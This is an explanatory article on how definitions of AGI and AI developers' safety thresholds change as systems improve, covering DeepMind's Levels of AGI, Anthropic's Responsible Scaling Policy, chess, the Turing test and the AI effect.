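# How AGI Definitions and AI Safety Thresholds Change as Systems Improve

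## What can change when an AI scale is revised

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, but the term doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or how to check. For decades the answers had little practical effect. Now companies raise capital on the promise of AGI, and leading developers have policies that tie extra safeguards to what their models can do. Both practices need a way to measure a system's progress, and in both cases people have revised the scale as systems approached its thresholds.

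Some of these yardsticks are descriptive scales, which assign a system a level without requiring any action. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed one of the most cited, the "Levels of AGI". The scale runs from "No AI" through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Exceptional to Superhuman. A Competent AGI performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an Expert AGI at least at the 90th. In September 2023 the group rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging.

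A safety threshold is a level of capability, set in a developer's policy, that should trigger safeguards, a report or a pause when a model reaches it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had such thresholds since September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. In May 2025, a model that reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are stricter than the ASL-2 baseline. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes classifiers that monitor exchanges in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. It also describes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

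Every such scale is meant to measure a construct, such as general intelligence or the ability to help build a weapon. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the scale relies on an operationalization, a concrete test or rule that stands in for it. Disputes over moved goalposts usually concern either the construct or the operationalization, but a revision can change other parts of the scale too.

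### Five places where a change can occur

- The construct. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Anyone who swaps one for the other keeps the word and changes the subject.
- The line. In March 2025, as Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to the RSP, the company split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress.
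- The test. By October 2024 Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation, while still aiming at work that takes an expert two to eight hours.
- The standard of evidence. ASL-3 applied to models that had reached a threshold and also to models that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. A rule limited to models shown to have the capability would have let Claude Opus 4, whose status was still open at its release, go out under ASL-2.
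- The consequence. The first RSP contained a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

These five changes are partly substitutes for one another. A developer that wants to avoid a verdict can raise the threshold, pick a harder test or demand stronger proof, and the system ends up with the same status. If the developer changes the consequence instead, the verdict stands but the developer has to do less in response. The changes also differ in how easily outsiders notice them. A new percentile in a published table is hard to miss, but a decision by staff to require more evidence before they call a threshold crossed may never appear in print.

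### A new verdict under the old text

A system's rating can change without any edit to the scale if people interpret the wording differently. The DeepMind scale requires a Competent AGI to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Suppose a system does so on 60 of 100 tasks and falls well short on the other 40. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging if "most" means nearly all. There is also no agreed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous classification would need a standardized benchmark, and they describe the requirements for one but don't provide it.

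The phrase "well-educated adult" has the same weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that AI systems of 2023–2025 already counted as AGI because they outperformed such an adult on many cognitive tasks. With the same phrase and the same evidence, the claim can hold if AGI is judged by the number of tasks and the selection of tasks is accepted, but it fails if a system must match the adult across the full range of mental abilities, because these systems had severe deficits in long-term memory.

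A safety threshold can have this problem too. The RSP of February 2026 contained a criterion about AI compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, or only doubling the productivity of researchers. The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. In April, Anthropic specified that it had meant the pace of progress, which is probably harder to double, and said that the substance of the policy had not significantly changed. That is fair for readers who had already understood the criterion that way, but the threshold went up for anyone who had thought it referred to productivity.

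A less clear case followed in November 2026. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at that time covered a doubling that the company would "observe or expect". According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders on 2 November that it might imminently meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, based on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy text was the same on both dates. Either the forecasts changed or the company began to give them more weight, and outsiders cannot tell which because some of the forecasts are confidential.

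These are all examples of definition drift, a change over time in what a label or threshold means in practice, whether or not its text changes.

### Visible, principled and opportunistic revision

A revision is visible when the old rule, the new rule, the date and the stated reason are all public. Anthropic keeps past versions of the RSP online, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones, and has committed to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) opens with a section on what had changed in the policy, including two updated thresholds. Double scoring, in which the reviser judges the same system under both rules and publishes both results, makes a revision more fully visible.

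A revision can be visible without being a good one. It is principled if the reason for it would hold whatever verdict the revised scale produced. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which presents itself as a successor to the DeepMind levels, is a plausible example. It argues that existing measures don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Those problems would be worth fixing whether current systems' ratings rose or fell as a result.

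A revision is opportunistic when someone makes it because they want the verdict or other consequences it brings. The best-known form is goalpost moving, in which someone changes a criterion to avoid the verdict that a system has met it or soon will. Lowering a bar to announce a success is just as opportunistic, but it has no equally familiar name. The AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, can look like goalpost moving even when nobody intends it.

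Anthropic includes a version of this distinction in its own policy, where it says it will "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. The word "strive" leaves room for exceptions, but Anthropic has at least identified in advance a bad reason for lowering its goals.

Motives are hard to observe, so critics usually argue from the timing and direction of a change. Both are evidence, but weaker than they seem, since honest revisers also tend to act late because the flaws in a test often show up only when a system gets near the top of it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out undecided, and that opportunists change a rule just before a system would cross it in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for principled revisers. A last-minute change then moves the odds of opportunism from 1:1 to 3:2, a probability of 60%. If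 the change also loosens the rule, and opportunists loosen 95% of the time compared with 50% for principled revisers, the odds rise to about 2.85:1, or 74%. This calculation assumes the two clues are independent, which probably makes the case for opportunism look too strong. Even a probability of 74% is a reason to ask questions, well short of a finding. A long run of changes that all favour the reviser would be much stronger evidence than any single change.

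Real cases have this ambiguity. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Loosening the requirement just after missing it looks convenient, but the stated reason, that rushed testing gives worse results, would apply equally to a company that had never missed a deadline. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from the same month, announced Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under that standard. Suspicion is harder to dismiss in this case, since the company was about to be held to the rule it had just relaxed. But the same change could also have come about because staff preparing to apply the standard found that its wording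 covered more than intended.

### Who gains from which direction

A sceptic who has long said that AGI is far off benefits from a higher bar, because each new system then falls short. A vendor raising money benefits from a lower bar, because it can then claim to have reached AGI. But Aguilera Briones observes that the same company may want to tell investors that AGI has arrived and regulators that it hasn't. He doesn't infer motive from benefit. He holds that an author with an interest in a definition can still write a sound one, though the interest should be disclosed.

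AI developers have an incentive to raise safety thresholds, because a higher threshold postpones safeguards, and safeguards cost money. Anthropic acknowledges that its ASL-3 classifiers add moderately to computing costs and may occasionally affect legitimate queries. Delaying deployment can cost far more. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic argued that a chief executive with the power to decide on deployment is "hugely incentivized" to go ahead, because holding back might jeopardize the company. The incentive should be strongest for thresholds that concern automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, the core of the business plan.

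Reputation and disclosure duties can give developers reasons to accept a stricter verdict. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before it had determined that the model needed it, and eighteen months later declared its research threshold met. If developers always resisted verdicts that burdened them, we would expect neither decision. But the first was partly due to a rule that already covered models not shown to be far enough below the threshold. In the second case, a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk early, and some investors may see AI accelerating the company's research as good news. Anthropic also had less to gain from denying that it had crossed the threshold, because by November 2026 crossing it did not by itself commit the company to a pause.

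### When revision is right

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic defence of changing a definition. He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves the same purpose better. In one of his examples, "fish" in everyday speech once meant any animal that lived in water, and zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that excluded whales. Nobody accuses the zoologists of moving the goalposts, because the narrower concept supported more general statements about animals and would have been useful whether or not it included whales.

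Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Aguilera Briones applies these requirements to AGI. Similarity rules out even an exact definition if a system can satisfy it on a narrow set of tasks chosen by whoever claims the system is AGI. Fruitfulness depends on what the definition is used for. A definition used to settle public claims that AGI has arrived should not produce false positives, but one used to trigger early protective action can tolerate them. The same change may therefore improve a descriptive scale and damage a safety threshold. For example, requiring firm proof of a capability is good practice when deciding what label a system deserves, but it can mean acting too late when deciding whether to guard against a weapon.

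Some disputes will continue however precisely the terms are defined. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some ideas, such as those of art and politics, "essentially contested concepts" because competent people endlessly dispute the proper use of words that both describe and evaluate. Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's features in "intelligence" but leaves open whether it meets all his conditions. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) similarly argues that to call behaviour intelligent is partly to call it good, so every definition of AGI contains a choice about what to value. For example, Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills for AGI, but the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak does, since a machine must walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. No experiment will show which is correct, and someone who switches from one to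 the other may sincerely have changed their mind about what matters.

That defence is much weaker for a weapons threshold. Whether a model can significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical weapon is mostly a question of fact, though it may be hard to test. Values matter in deciding how much risk to accept and how much proof to demand. A developer that moves such a threshold can hardly argue that the concept is contested. It needs a reason like the zoologists', one that would still hold if the change made its next model harder to release.

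## Chess, the Turing test and the AI effect

For decades the two best-known tests of machine intelligence were beating the world chess champion and passing for human in conversation. Machines have now done both, and each time many people concluded that the test had been a poor one. Neither test had an official version that an organisation could revise, so the evidence that the standard changed is what individuals said before and after machines met it.

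### Where the idea comes from

Writers on the AI effect usually cite McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. She wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was a "chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'". The quotation, which appears on the blog Daring Fireball (2016), is usually cited to page 204 of the book's 2004 edition. McCorduck also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't yet solved.

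The other common source is a saying that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979): "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Hofstadter credited the right person but apparently misquoted him. Tesler wrote in *CV*, a page on his own website, that he had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in about 1970. His recollection is the only evidence for that wording. The two versions differ in meaning. Hofstadter's is about the name of a research field, which can stop calling chess programs AI without anyone changing their mind about intelligence, while Tesler's is about how people see themselves. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

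### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter also predicted that any program able to beat anyone at chess would not be only a chess program. "They will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He offered this as a personal opinion that might change as AI developed.

The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that people generally considered skilful chess to require thinking, and that a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking. In 1965 Alexander Kronrod, a Russian mathematician, called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general.

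IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without having general intelligence. Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* recounts that Deep Blue won the first game of their February 1996 match, but Kasparov recovered to win 4–2. Kasparov lost the May 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5, the first match defeat of his career, according to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million moves per second. Early chess programs had imitated some features of human play, but programmers later dropped these features in favour of computing power.

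In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that the 1996 match had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's prediction. Deep Blue could not learn, form abstractions or answer the question "What is checkmate?" But Davis also thought the match had proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in another sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them.

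Hofstadter changed his mind about chess after the 1996 match, in which Deep Blue won one game but lost to Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't", he told a reporter in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review. People often date this reversal to Kasparov's defeat fifteen months later. Hofstadter no longer linked chess to general intelligence, but he still believed that computers were not becoming intelligent.

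Many others reacted in the same way in 1997. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. After Deep Blue proved him and others wrong, McDermott (1997) wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that a lot of people were "rushing to assure us" that the machine was not actually intelligent. A columnist in the Denver weekly Westword called Deep Blue a glorified washer-dryer, and wrote that computers could not conceive of a real thought, such as going out for a hot fudge sundae, and never would.

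Kasparov was more impressed. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described a pawn sacrifice in the first game of their 1996 match as "a wonderful and extremely human move". After his defeat he said the machine's judgement of positions had troubled him more than its speed, and IBM's team agreed that this judgement was the main improvement.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also expected people to generally accept by then that computers think, as The New Atlantis recounts. So he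 predicted that the meaning of "thinking" would widen to include machines, the reverse of the AI effect.

The 70% figure was a forecast, but some people later treated it as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that started in 1991, was stricter. It reserved its grand prize for a system that passed robustly and, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), never awarded it before the contest ended in 2020.

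*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the most careful test so far, with results first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median of eight messages each.

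Some versions of the models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human and were given background such as recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen that prompt and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

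| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

These figures let us score the same systems under two rules. Turing's forecast implies that the machine should win at least 30% of games. On the overall figures, GPT-4.5 and Llama both did so even without the persona. Jones and Bergen required a win rate not significantly below 50%, and only the versions with the persona met that standard in both groups. Raising the bar from 30% to 50% therefore changed some verdicts, but there was good reason to raise it, because a chatbot from the 1960s came within three percentage points of Turing's figure among the Prolific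 workers.

The 50% rule is easier to pass with a small sample. Llama with the persona won 45% of its 108 games against undergraduates, which counted as a pass. The same win rate over about 320 games would have been significantly below 50% in a simple one-sided test at the 5% level. This doesn't affect the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, which won well over half its games in both groups.

Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Interrogators still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama, but the extra time may have helped them somewhat. All the new participants came from Prolific, and in the five-minute games with Prolific participants, Llama had won 65% and ELIZA 27%.

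Critics raised new objections after the first results. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that such tests are very simple versions of Turing's idea, in which people perform poorly, and that by the logic of the test a machine should never score above 50%. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ too, so one of two real people might regularly seem more human than the other. That is a fair reply if the question is whether GPT-4.5 seems human, but the critics have a point if the question is whether it is indistinguishable from a human, because an interrogator who learned to choose the less convincing witness would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 73% of games. Llama, at 56%, came closer to being indistinguishable.

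In a spoken version of the test, reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system in English to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers. This doesn't overturn the typed result, because Turing specified written answers so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator.

### Moved goalposts or failed proxies

One explanation for these reactions, which Tesler held, is that critics changed their standards for intelligence to protect human distinctiveness. McCorduck took a similar view, writing on the website Edge that the central issue was the "social, not scientific, definition of 'thinking'", and that the resistance came from a generation of intellectuals who took their identity mainly from their intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a friend's guess that most people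 in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. The article also notes that Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to preserve humanity's distinction.

The other explanation is that chess and conversation were always proxies for general intelligence. Passing a test is evidence of general intelligence only if systems without it usually fail. In 1979 nobody had seen a machine play chess at championship level, so Hofstadter had to guess what such a machine would be like. Deep Blue was a counterexample to his guess. On this view, people learned something about chess and were right to revise the test.

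One way to tell the explanations apart is whether critics stated their objection before a machine passed. Critics of the Turing test had done so. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program could give all the right answers without understanding any of them, and others had long worried that human judges are too easily fooled. Chess is less clear. Hofstadter had predicted the opposite beforehand. Davis recalled finding that prediction far-fetched in 1979, but admitted that this might be hindsight.

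However, an early objection can still be an attempt to protect human distinctiveness. Grabiner (1986), in a history of disputes over AI, described philosophers who were alarmed, "irrespective of what the programs of their time actually did", by the argument that if a machine can think, a thinking being is just a machine. These critics never had to move a goalpost, because no program could have satisfied them. So it also matters whether a critic names something that a better machine could do. Davis did when he pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't explain checkmate. Any current chatbot can explain it and can also talk about poetry, so people who criticized Deep Blue for lacking those abilities should give later systems some credit for having them. The Westword columnist, who said that computers would never think, left no room for such credit.

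Davis was less even-handed about the match itself. He treated Kasparov's victory as evidence for the power of human abstraction, but added that his essential point would stand even if the next program won. If Kasparov's win counts as evidence, a loss should also count, at least a little.

*Summits and Goalposts*, a post by the blogger gus1365199, proposes a related check, borrowed from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and an observer found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, kept adding epicycles that accounted for known movements but predicted nothing new. A critic of AI who responds to a passed test by explaining what was missing and proposing a new test for it resembles the astronomers who predicted Neptune, while one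 who only explains why the latest success doesn't count resembles the Ptolemaic astronomers.

The best evidence that the Turing test is a poor proxy comes from the experiment itself. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it is plainly the more capable system. That would be a problem for the test even if every language model had lost. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Telling GPT-4.5 what kind of person to imitate roughly doubled its win rate, from 36% to 73%, without any change to the model. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% involved small talk.

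Jones and Bergen don't accept that the models won by simple tricks alone, since a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. This is a good argument that the models are skilled at imitation, but it doesn't show that imitation requires general intelligence. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the way machines pass the test "forces us to rethink what it measures", and he and Jones suggest that it now measures humanlikeness. In 1950, a lack of intelligence may have been the main way to tell a machine from a person, but other differences matter more now that computers are good at mathematics and chess. If so, the test was a better proxy for intelligence when Turing proposed it than it is today, even though its rules are the same.

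On balance, the proxy explanation fits both cases better. Anyone could check that Deep Blue was narrow, and the comparison with ELIZA exposes a flaw in the Turing test whichever side wins. But both explanations can be true of the same person. Someone may badly want people to be special and still be right that chess doesn't require general intelligence. That wish probably affects when people look for flaws, since few examined these tests as closely while machines were failing them.

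### The complaint that the bar has fallen

Some critics, including Hofstadter, make the opposite complaint, that the field lowered the bar for what counts as AI. He had wanted AI to explain how people think, but found that the mainstream had embraced a new aim, "to make machines perform in any way possible", as James Somers put it in a profile excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013). "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter says in another excerpt, Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He thought Deep Blue revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He had begun to distance himself from the field almost as soon as he joined it, so his complaint predates Deep Blue's win.

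Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, agree that the aim became more modest but consider the change sensible. They attribute the success of mainstream AI partly to researchers "scaling down the ambitions of AGI" and working on specific problems instead. They also call a car's cruise control "intelligent" in the simplest sense.

Both complaints can be correct because they concern different words. People came to use "AI" for narrow programs that perform well, but to reserve "intelligence" for more than those programs could do. They then needed a separate name for the broader ambition of building general intelligence, and "AGI" became a popular one in the 2000s. The physicist Mark Gubrud had introduced the term in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

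The term AGI soon had the same problem. Alpcan and colleagues repeat a joke among researchers that once someone solves an AI problem, it is no longer of interest to AGI. Their examples of former AGI problems include chess, Go, poker and the Turing test. They counted the Turing test among AI's "undeniable successes" in 2017, eight years before Jones and Bergen announced the first pass of the three-party version.

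## Levels of AGI and the claims that AGI has arrived

In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models such as GPT-4 already were AGI, because they could handle so many topics and tasks. OpenAI's charter required AGI to be much more capable. On the "Levels of AGI" scale, which Morris and colleagues published the same year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI was level 1, Emerging AGI, and OpenAI's was closest to level 4. Level 2, Competent AGI, best matched most other definitions, and Morris and colleagues thought that reaching it might bring rapid social change.

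### How the levels work

The scale rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Deep Blue therefore gets a high performance rating for chess but does not count as general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
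| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

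"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill being tested. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as general, a system must also have metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills. It doesn't need to be conscious or deployed, because the scale measures what a system could do.

The early preprint's table lists the best language models of 2023 twice, as Emerging general systems and as Competent narrow ones at a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed a graded scale of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the DeepMind scale treats generality as binary. Classification then depends heavily on one undefined boundary, and a system that can do a third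 of human tasks may have to go in the same column as one that can do two thirds.

### Five versions and one set of ratings

Morris and colleagues posted five versions of the paper between November 2023 and September 2025. They altered the title slightly to meet a conference's formatting rules and renamed level 4, which had been "Virtuoso". Neither edit could change any system's rating, because level 4 kept its cut-off at the 99th percentile and its two examples.

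The latest version of *Levels of AGI* also still dates its ratings of general systems to September 2023 and lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", although GPT-5 had come out by then. Readers can easily mistake these old ratings for new ones. Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* cites the 2025 update as evidence that AI had reached Emerging but not Competent AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name "ChatGPT4.5" among the paper's examples, but the early preprint lists only "ChatGPT". OpenAI has replaced the model behind that product several times, so readers can apply the old rating to a new model that nobody has tested.

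"Emerging" may still have been the right rating in 2025. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, implied this in early 2026 when he said that AGI "could arrive in 5 years" (quoted in Todd). But an executive's forecast is weaker evidence for a rating than test results.

The group's next paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, came out in March 2026. Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg are authors on both papers. The new paper replaces the open-ended list of tasks with ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. It also changes the comparison group to a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The stated reason is to cover the full range of human ability while still testing knowledge that people usually gain through education.

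These changes have opposite effects. The new comparison group makes the standard easier to meet, because a typical school leaver is easier to beat at specialist work than a typical specialist. But a system that falls below the sample's median on even one of the ten faculties has, by the paper's account, significant cognitive weaknesses, which is stricter than a rule about "most" tasks. Nobody can yet tell which effect is larger, because the paper's three example profiles are hypothetical. The paper describes existing tests as inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

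### Ten domains worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, gives real models a score. It says AGI has become "a constantly moving goalpost" and tries to keep the definition fixed by making it numerical. The paper starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the version of the theory it draws on has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. Their definition has ten domains worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI.

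| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

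Full marks in a domain require only what well-educated people can often do. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems would not score higher. This cap is sensible if the aim is to measure breadth, but it means the score can stay the same while AI changes a great deal.

"A Definition of AGI" weights its domains equally to prioritize breadth, but other weights would change the totals. If long-term memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would score 52%. If a system's total were its lowest domain score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, despite the 30-point difference between them under equal weights.

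The definition also allows the test to change. It specifies tasks and gives examples but doesn't fix the questions, so anyone can assess a model by hand and add the best evaluations available at the time. Developers can't easily train a model to pass such a test, but two assessors could score the same model differently, and a 2027 assessment may be harder than a 2025 one under the same definition.

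No 2026 model appears to have a published score. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores from the 2025 paper. The 57% score is for a model that is more than a year old, so it may not reflect the state of AI today.

### Which humans, how many tasks, what tools

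The choice of comparison group can settle a rating by itself. Take GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled in September 2026, and the skill of programming. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by a research and advisory firm, notes that Astra wrote its own Python code libraries while solving unfamiliar games. Suppose that one in 20 adults with a secondary education can program. If a share *s* of the group has a skill, and the system beats a share *p* of those people and everyone without the skill, its percentile in the whole group is

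1 − *s*(1 − *p*).

With *s* at 5%, Astra would be at the 95th percentile even if *p* were zero, meaning that every human programmer was better. That would make it an Expert by the DeepMind cut-offs. If we compare it only with programmers, as the 2023 scale requires, it must beat half of them to count as Competent and 90% to count as Expert. Astra may well do both, but its ability to write a working library doesn't show that it does.

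The choice of comparison group matters much less for tasks that nearly everyone can do. In early 2026, Todd's list of tasks at which AI was still worse than almost all humans included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and learning from experience over more than about a week. AI may have caught up on some of these since, but where it hasn't, it will still fall short of a less skilled comparison group. The choice therefore matters most to someone who counts tasks and includes a lot of specialist work.

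How many tasks a system must pass is just as unsettled. Within a few sentences, Morris and colleagues suggest three different rules. Under the first, a system isn't an AGI at a given level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Under the second, it can be assumed to have reached the level if it passes "the majority" of a future benchmark, including tasks that testers add. Under the third, it must pass a share of tasks that they decline to specify but say will probably be "a very high percentage" below 100%. They also want a "living benchmark" that keeps gaining tasks, because no list could cover everything a general intelligence can do. But whoever adds the tasks could then keep any system from qualifying by adding ones it fails.

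The software around a model also affects its score. According to Forrester, Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the test organiser's own harness, the software that connects a model to a task, but 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved its memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including built-in tools, and giving people the same access to external tools. The paper accepts the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. Human ability depends on tools too. One reader of Todd's essay objected to all definitions relative to human ability because an expert with mathematical software can do far more than the same expert with a pencil.

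A system's rating can even depend on the skill of its users. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write good enough prompts.

### "AGI has arrived"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has twice announced that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited GPT-6 Astra and promised 400,000 more of the processors that Nvidia sells, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Revell (2026),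 in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 of them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, replied within hours. Forrester quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus had set out his position three days before Huang's post in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), a response to claims by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that Astra was AGI. He called the model impressive and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance. He did not accept that success on ARC-AGI proved general intelligence, and he wanted to know how Astra would do on ten tasks from a bet he had made in 2024.

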